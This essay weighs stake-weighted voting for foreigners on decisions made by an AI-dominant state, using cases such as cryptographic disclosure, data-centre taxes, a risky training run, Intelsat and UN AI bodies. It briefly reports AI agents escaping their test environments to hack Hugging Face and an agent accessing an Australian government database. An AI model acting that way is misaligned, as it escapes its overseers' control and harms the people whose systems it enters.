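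There are good reasons for some secrecy. Publishing the methods would help attackers everywhere, and both governments saw no immediate threat. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, a critical account by the privacy and security specialist Soghoian (2026), calls for cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk, and for the civilian agency that sets US cryptographic standards to speak for the government instead of the NSA. It does not call for publishing an attack.

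The harder choice is whether to tell the US government first or to tell every country's cybersecurity agency confidentially at the same time. In the table, earlier notice is worth 1 unit to each foreigner, and a head start is worth 1.5 units to each American. Some of that benefit to Americans could come at foreigners' expense, since the NSA also intercepts foreign communications. Telling every agency creates a 5 per cent chance of a leak, in which everyone would lose 10 units. On balance, each foreigner gains 0.5 units from wide notice and each American loses 2.

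A national vote would keep the American head start, while a stake-weighted vote would end it. The stake-weighted result reverses, however, if the overall chance of a leak exceeds about 9 per cent. To stay below that with 190 agencies, each agency's chance of leaking would have to be less than about 1 in 2,000, which seems optimistic. Foreigners might well prefer to tell a smaller group of trustworthy agencies from several continents.

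Foreign governments don't always act for foreign people, either. Imagine that 2 million dissidents and exiles use encrypted messages to hide from governments that would imprison them, and that each would lose 100 units if those governments learned of the flaw early. They would all oppose telling every agency about it. Their 200 million units would hardly matter in a stake-weighted vote, where other foreigners have almost 4 billion units on the opposite side. They would meet the vital-interest threshold for a vote, and in this case they would vote with the Americans.

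For such people it might be best to inform the makers of widely used software first. Whitehouse pointed out that devices with automatic updates will get the stronger encryption without their owners doing anything, so a repair can reach an exile's phone without officials in the exile's home country hearing about it. That would do little for people whose old phones no longer receive updates, many of whom live in poorer countries.

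The public can't vote on whether to reveal a secret without learning it, so people would have to vote in advance on a general rule, such as a deadline for informing other countries, or choose representatives who could see the details. The NSA may already be setting such a rule without the world's voters. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the agency has halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed a "first look" at any future findings. The proposal would put America first in the order of disclosure before anyone knew what the next flaw was or whom it endangered.

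### Taxing data centres

In June 2026, Virginia approved the first statewide US tax specifically on data centres' electricity use (Taylor 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Washington State's governor has proposed ending the state's last tax exemption for new data centres, which would raise more than $25 million a year. The plan would also set strict water standards and stop data centres from driving up other customers' electricity bills (Robinson, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*). Most of what is at stake in these measures is local.

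Foreigners have a stake mainly through the price of AI services. Collins (2026) reports in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that the repeal of tax exemptions in several states could raise data centres' costs by 7 per cent or more. Suppose a national tax had a similar effect on costs and raised the prices of AI services by 3 per cent. A foreigner who spent $20 a year on them would lose 60 cents. If the tax left each American $30 better off, even after paying the higher prices, each foreigner would have 2 per cent as much at stake as an American. With each American's weight set at 1, Americans would have a total weight of 340 million and foreigners 158 million, so the tax would pass.

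If foreigners spent $50 a year on average, each would lose $1.50, which is 5 per cent of an American's gain. Together they would have 395 million units and could defeat the tax if they all opposed it. Officials would have to estimate the losses of 7.9 billion people to within a few cents to know whether a country could tax its own buildings. Measuring losses in money also understates what poor foreigners have at stake.

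Outsiders would need even smaller stakes to outweigh residents on a tax in a single U.S. state. Virginia has about 9 million people, so outsiders, including other Americans, would outweigh Virginians once their average stake exceeded about a thousandth of the average Virginian's.

The threshold handles this case better than weighting does. No foreigner loses anything close to a vital interest, so the decision stays with the state's citizens. People who think self-government entitles citizens to control internal matters would also leave the decision to them.

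### When experts disagree about what AI will do

An official setting these weights would need forecasts of AI progress, and forecasters disagree widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would probably match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, from the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

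Disagreement about speed has little effect on the vote about the training run. If both the benefits and the danger depend on AI becoming that powerful, raising the chance of that from 20 to 80 per cent multiplies everyone's stake by four, so each side's share of the weight stays the same.

The speed of AI progress matters much more for the tax on American buildings. Suppose a foreigner's stake is 2 per cent of an American's if progress is slow, but 20 per cent if it is fast, because people everywhere will then depend on AI services. If Americans gain the same amount either way, foreigners have most of the weight once the chance of fast progress exceeds about 13 per cent. At Erdil's 20 per cent, foreigners have 442 million units against 340 million, and could defeat the tax. An official who thought the chance was 10 per cent would give them 300 million, and the tax would pass.

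The chance of catastrophe matters most for the training run. The next table varies only that chance and keeps the benefits at 100 units for each American and 20 for each foreigner.

| Chance of catastrophe | Effect on each American | Effect on each foreigner | Foreigners' share of the weight | Stake-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | +90 | +10 | 72% | Permits |
| 1 in 5,000 | +80 | 0 | 0% | Permits |
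| 1 in 2,000 | +50 | −30 | 93% | Refuses |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | −80 | 100% | Refuses |
| 1 in 100 | −900 | −980 | 96% | Refuses |

As the risk of death rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000, foreigners go from having no votes to having all of them. Probably no one could estimate such a risk to within a factor of five. It is also very strange that foreigners get no say at 1 in 5,000 because their benefits and their risk of death exactly cancel out, when the decision could kill them all.

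An official could combine the experts' estimates, but whether the run passes can depend on the method. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, and the run fails. The geometric mean, which is a tenth of the higher estimate and ten times the lower, is 1 in 10,000, and the run passes. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average is the better choice, because a person's expected loss is proportional to the probability.

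Even a correct average leaves out some of what people have at stake. The first expert estimates that each foreigner loses 80 units, and the second that each gains 19. These estimates average to a loss of 30.5, but the sizes of the two stakes, 80 and 19, average 49.5. For each American, the estimates are 0 and a gain of 99, so the average size is also 49.5. If officials weighted votes by these average sizes, everyone in the world would have an equal vote on the run.

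An advantage of this method is that officials would not have to decide which expert was right. Each person would vote according to the forecast they found more convincing, much as Brighouse and Fleurbaey want voters to judge for themselves which option is better for them. But the method would no longer guarantee good results. If foreigners divided evenly between the two experts, their votes would cancel out, and Americans who trusted the optimist would get the run approved even though the averaged forecast showed it doing far more harm than good.

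It also gives extreme forecasts a lot of influence. If one of ten experts put the risk at 10 per cent, that estimate would add about 1,000 units to everyone's average and far outweigh the other nine. Everyone's weight would then be nearly equal, and Americans would have about 4 per cent of the total. American officials would have a strong reason to leave that expert off the panel, and foreign officials would have an equally strong reason to insist on including them.

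## Whether an AI-dominant state could be brought to share power by stake

An AI-dominant state would lose control over many of its own decisions if foreigners' stakes were counted, so it would need a reason to agree. The people who would gain most from the change are poorly placed to give it one. Thomas Christiano explains why in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024). He applies the proportionality principle to bargains as well as votes, but notes that free bargaining tends to give more power to those with less at stake. Whoever has least to lose if talks fail can most easily walk away, and can therefore demand better terms. Marx saw this in the labour market, where a worker who needs a job to live faces an employer who can do without that worker.

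Suppose a poor country wants access to a medical AI system that only the dominant state can supply. Without a deal, the poor country loses 100 units and the dominant state loses 5. The poor country has about 95 per cent of the total stake, so under proportionality it should largely set the terms. In practice the dominant state can set them, because it loses little by waiting for the poor country to agree.

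Christiano lists four remedies for workers. A government can redistribute resources so that losing a job is less of a disaster, regulate pay and conditions, or write rules of bargaining that help unions. Workers and owners can also replace bargaining with joint decisions, as German companies partly do. Most of these remedies rely on a government with authority over both sides, and no government has authority over an AI-dominant state. But workers can form a union without a government's help. A union raises the employer's stakes without changing the workers', because an employer who refuses the union's terms loses the whole workforce. Other countries could band together and raise the dominant state's stakes in the same way if they had something it needed.

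### The precedent of Intelsat

The United States has previously shared control of a technology it dominated. Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, tells its history. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially any economically useful mental task as well as the best people.) The Americans had the money and technology to build the system alone, and their allies did not press them hard to share it. They shared it mainly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a system imposed by one country would have served that purpose badly. They also needed other governments to allow ground stations and to agree on radio frequencies.

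Intelsat gave its members votes in proportion to their use of the system, which it first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States got 60.1 per cent of the votes. New members could take no more than 17 per cent between them, and the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed 12.5 points on top of the American vote, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. If members still disagreed about matters such as the budget or launches after sixty days, 8.5 extra points were enough, which was exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan had together.

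Use is probably a better guide to stakes than money, since a country that makes many calls will suffer if the satellites fail. But a country with few telephones got few votes, even though its first reliable link to the rest of the world may have mattered more to it than one more transatlantic line did to the Americans. The United States also kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because it expected them to want one vote per nation.

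In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. The Americans had promised in 1964 to renegotiate, in return for a quick agreement on favourable terms. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Americans gave up later influence, which they valued less, for early control. Forethought notes that a state whose lead in AI was growing might be less willing to make that trade.

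### Votes in an international AI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat to AI. Nine founding members would build AGI together and ban large training runs outside the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Only countries could vote, and their voting power would be based on their equity in the project.

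| Holder | Share of equity | What the share depends on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Investment |
| The other eight founders | 15% | Investment |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Half equal for each country, half by population |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | Purchase |

These shares mostly track contributions. As an estimate of stakes, 52 per cent for the United States would be right only if the average foreigner had about 4 per cent as much at stake as the average American. Only the 5 per cent allocated by population gives weight to people as such, and it does so as if everyone had the same amount at stake.

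Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the other founders could therefore block a major decision. The rest of the world could not block one, because the founders, with about 9 per cent of the world's population, would together hold 67 per cent of the equity, just over the two-thirds needed.

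Countries outside the founding group could buy more influence, but the reserved equity would give them very little. Ethiopia's part of it would be about 0.11 per cent, close to its share of votes at the IMF. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have seats on the board, and even India's part of the reserved equity would be only about 0.9 per cent. If companies bought all the equity for sale, the shares without votes might not be counted. The United States alone would then have 52 of the remaining 77 points, more than two-thirds.

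Forethought calls the project's membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one country. That may be right, but this is a reason to share power with those who can obstruct the project, not a reason to think the shares are fair.

Another plan would keep AI development in companies and encourage people around the world to buy shares in them. A reader commenting on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objects that this seems to legitimise extra influence for founders and early investors. The plan would also leave out people with no savings, however much they had at stake.

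### What other countries could offer or threaten

Allies have more to bargain with over AI than they had over satellites. American AI companies depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan and on the Dutch company ASML, whose machines those factories use. Forethought suggests that allies could offer to share costs, provide skilled researchers and give the project priority for chips. They could also threaten to withhold chips or machines, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival system together. Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments might act very differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all control over their future.

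The countries with this leverage are those that make things the dominant state needs, and they are rarely the ones with most at stake. Bangladesh, for example, makes no chipmaking machines, though Christiano says of climate negotiations that the average Bangladeshi has far more to lose than the average American. A coalition of suppliers would have good reason to bargain for votes for its own members, and Bangladesh would then face nine powerful states instead of one. Poorer countries could do better by joining the coalition before it negotiated, if the suppliers wanted their markets or support.

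This leverage may also be temporary. A threat to cut off supplies would be much less effective once the dominant state had its own chip factories, or enough chips to finish the work.

A commitment to share power is easiest to get while nobody knows who will lead, for the same reason that a formula for stakes is easiest to agree on before anyone has chosen a valley to flood. Suppose two states are racing for dominance. The winner would get 100 units and the loser 10, but if they agreed in advance to share control, each would get 70, because they would avoid the expense and dangers of the race. A state with an even chance of winning expects 55 units from racing, so it should sign. Once it thinks its chance is better than two in three, it expects more than 70 units from racing and should refuse.

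Once it had won, though, the leader would gain 30 units by breaking its promise. Forethought's answer is partly physical: the project would put half its data centres outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have a switch that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could run one unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This is a much stronger guarantee than a signed promise. But a switch, like any veto, can only block what the project does. It can't make the project develop a treatment for a disease of poor countries, and it protects only the governments that have one.

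The United States has shown little interest in any of this. In February 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September he told the UN Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same article mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. China is the one country with models nearly as good as America's, so the deal is roughly what we would expect from Christiano's argument.

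### A hearing at the United Nations

Other countries can be heard through two bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly agreed to create without a vote in August 2025. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel forty experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any country. They write an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue lasts up to two days and ends with a summary by its co-chairs. Neither body may cover military AI, which excludes some of the decisions in which foreigners have most at stake.

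The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The summary records calls to give developing countries both access to AI and the means to shape and govern it. Just before the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres promised "every nation at the same table" (United Nations, 2026). A five-minute speech from each delegation would have taken nearly fourteen hours in total.

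A forum where every nation has a seat doesn't match influence to stakes any more closely than the IMF does. A country of ten thousand people gets one delegation, the same as a country of a billion. This matters less in a discussion than it would in a vote, because speakers can persuade others however few people they represent, but nobody has to act on what they say.

The panel may be more useful than the Dialogue. In September it described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Reports like this could help countries without their own AI laboratories better understand what they have at stake. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such a panel must be free from political influence but pay enough attention to politics that governments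 can use its work. That balance would be much harder to keep if the panel estimated stakes for a weighted vote, since every figure would move votes from one country to another.

The Dialogue could become stronger. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. But the dominant state can veto the wording of any understanding that needs everyone's agreement.

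### Who would cast foreigners' votes

If an AI-dominant state did accept weighted votes, someone would have to cast the foreigners' share. Governments are the obvious choice because they already have diplomats, experts and the legal power to make agreements. But a government that casts its country's whole weight on one side can distort the result. Suppose three countries have equal populations and equal stakes in a proposal. It has 51 per cent support in two of them and 10 per cent in the third. If each government follows its majority, the proposal passes by 2 to 1, although only 37 per cent of the people want it. Governments could avoid this by splitting their votes.

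Splitting votes would not help people whose government doesn't represent them at all. Christiano thinks that adding up individuals' stakes may be roughly right for negotiations between states, but not for American companies, because their owners, managers and workers want such different things. The same doubt applies to a state that imprisons its critics. If an unelected government rules 100 million people whose stakes are high, weighting by stakes gives that government more power because its people are vulnerable. Terry Macdonald would let people affected by a multinational company bypass a government that serves the company better than it serves them, as Fung and Gray explain. Without such a bypass, excluding unelected governments would leave people who have no say at home with no say in the shared decision either.

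In a direct vote, people would speak for themselves. But an unelected government could control the polling stations, and billions of people would have to study a technical question whose outcome each could barely influence. Fung and Gray report Stilz's worry that a worldwide electorate might lack the information and media it would need to vote well.

A randomly chosen assembly avoids some of these problems. Organisers could make each person's chance of selection proportional to their stake, then give every member an equal vote. For the risky training run, where foreigners had 93 per cent of the weight, an assembly of 1,000 would have about 930 foreigners and 70 Americans. The members could take weeks to question experts, and could see secret information that no government would show to the public.

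If a proposal's supporters had 52 per cent of the total stake, an assembly of 1,000 would reject it by chance about one time in ten. A country with a ten-thousandth of the total stake would usually have nobody in the assembly. Members from repressive countries would need secret ballots, and perhaps protection for their families. These seem smaller problems than giving people's votes to the governments that repress them, but someone would still have to estimate everyone's stakes before the members could be chosen.

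### Whether AI could estimate stakes or speak for people

AI could make it much easier to estimate people's stakes. A system could interview billions of people in their own languages about their work, health and plans, and compare their answers with local records. This might show that a tax on AI services would hardly affect one town but would close the only clinic in another. The system could not settle which interests ought to count, or how one person's loss compares with another's. These questions are part of existing disputes about well-being, autonomy and justice, and a programmer's answer to them would be harder to notice than an official's.

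Whoever controls the system also controls the weights. In the case of the training run, lowering the estimated risk of catastrophe from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000 would cut the foreigners' share from 93 per cent to nothing. An AI-dominant state could do this by adjusting one forecast that hardly anyone else could check, without falsifying anybody's interview.

One safeguard would be for three countries to run separate systems and use the middle estimate. A government that controlled one system could not push the figure beyond the other two estimates. This works only if the systems are independent. If two of the countries had trained theirs on the output of the dominant state's model, all three might make the same mistakes.

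An AI system could also act as a person's delegate, learning their views and voting for them on questions they had no time to study. Unlike a small child with a trustee, the person could question the delegate and overrule it. But one model might vote on behalf of billions of people. If half the world's voters used the same model and it wrongly moved 4 per cent of their votes from the majority side to the minority, it could turn a majority of 51 to 49 into a defeat by the same margin.

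People may also object to a system that estimates their interests accurately without asking them. Iyad Rahwan has suggested that algorithms could combine a whole society's preferences. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) reply that this leaves out the value of taking part. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups divided goods with an algorithm's help. Participants did not think the algorithm fairer after being told how it worked, but they did after being allowed to discuss and change its division, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as evidence that people value being heard, but grant that the participants may just have found that they couldn't improve on the division. On either reading, people should be able to see and challenge an estimate of their stake.

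### The dispute over democratising AI

Wielinga and Buijsman, following the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, use "democratising AI" to mean putting AI under new forms of democratic control, beyond those that states already have, such as regulation.

Himmelreich opposes the call for broad participation in AI decisions. He argues that it is poorly justified because it doesn't meet a real need to make those decisions legitimate, and that it duplicates the work of existing institutions. Broad participation also takes a great deal of time and money, which can create new injustices, and it can leave some moral problems unnoticed. He adds that AI products cross borders so easily that they affect people all over the world, which makes it hard to say who should take part.

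The complaint about duplication is persuasive for Americans, who can already elect a Congress that regulates AI companies. It is much weaker for foreigners, because American institutions exclude them. The complaint about the burden of participating is stronger for them, since people with two jobs and a poor internet connection would find it hardest to take part. That burden is a reason not to ask everyone to take part in everything, but an assembly of 1,000 people would cost very little compared with a large training run.

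Wielinga and Buijsman think most arguments for democratising AI depend too much on results. If the only reason to include people is that they make AI systems better, that reason disappears once experts or companies can do better without them. Their own argument starts from how people ought to relate to one another. Developers treat the people their systems affect as equals when they listen to them and show that they take their needs seriously. Drawing on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, Wielinga and Buijsman add that people should help decide the conditions under which they act, so a group should have a share in governing any AI system that shapes what its members can do.

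This argument explains what would be wrong with a dominant state that always acted kindly. Even if the state gave every foreigner exactly what they would have won in a stake-weighted vote, they would depend on its goodwill and could do nothing if its next government felt differently. But the argument doesn't show that votes should be proportional to stakes. It supports equal votes within each affected group at least as well, and in some respects it supports only a real hearing, not a vote.

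One could also argue that AI companies' employees should have priority. They must follow their managers' orders or risk their jobs, they share a culture and purpose that help them make decisions together, and they know how the company works. Outsiders are merely affected by what the company does, so on this view it should hear them but need not give them an equal say. Employees who press for safer or fairer products are in a weak position, and more power within the company might protect them better than a panel of outsiders would.

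These are good reasons to give employees more power over their working lives, and probably to protect whistleblowers, but not to put employees ahead of outsiders when the company endangers people far away. An engineer's duty to obey a manager is irrelevant to how much risk a family in Lagos should bear. Employees may also own shares that will become very valuable if a dangerous project succeeds. Supporters of workplace democracy can reply that a democratic state would control the company from outside, but if that state is the dominant one, its voters make up about 4 per cent of the people exposed to the risk.

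### Warnings, consultation and reasons

A state that refuses to share votes might still accept weaker duties. Fung and Gray describe one modest use of the all-affected principle as a "democratic tripwire". If a decision damages people's important interests and they can't influence it, that is reason to investigate, even if the remedy turns out to be a right or a payment instead of a vote. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australians can't vote for the officials who regulate OpenAI. Under a tripwire, that and the intrusion would be enough to start an inquiry into what say Australia should have had.

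A duty to consult would apply before the damage was done. Even well-meaning outsiders can overlook serious effects, as a case in Fung and Gray's book suggests. The Gates Foundation put about $100 million into treating HIV and AIDS in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but over the same period infant mortality rose and deaths in childbirth rose sharply. Some critics blame the foundation's high salaries, which they say drew doctors and nurses away from ordinary care. Whether or not the critics are right, people in Botswana had little opportunity to tell the foundation what was happening. An AI company that offered a free diagnostic system to a poor country's hospitals could make a similar mistake, and it could consult the nurses first at almost no cost.

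Consultation is weak because a government can listen and then carry on as planned. A duty to give reasons makes this a little harder. Before permitting the risky training run, American officials would have to publish their estimate of the danger, the number of foreign deaths they expected, and their reasons for thinking the benefits justified them. They could still approve the run, but they would have to tell the world, including their own voters, that they were accepting about 4 million expected deaths, nearly all of them abroad. Foreign governments could use the figures to organise opposition, and courts or later governments could hold officials to what they had said.

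The UN's panel could do part of this without American consent. The General Assembly may review the panel's mandate in the session that opens in September 2027, and could ask the panel to report each year on which countries' people bear the risks of the largest AI projects. To do this well, the panel would need the companies' test results, but its mandate does not currently require companies to share them.
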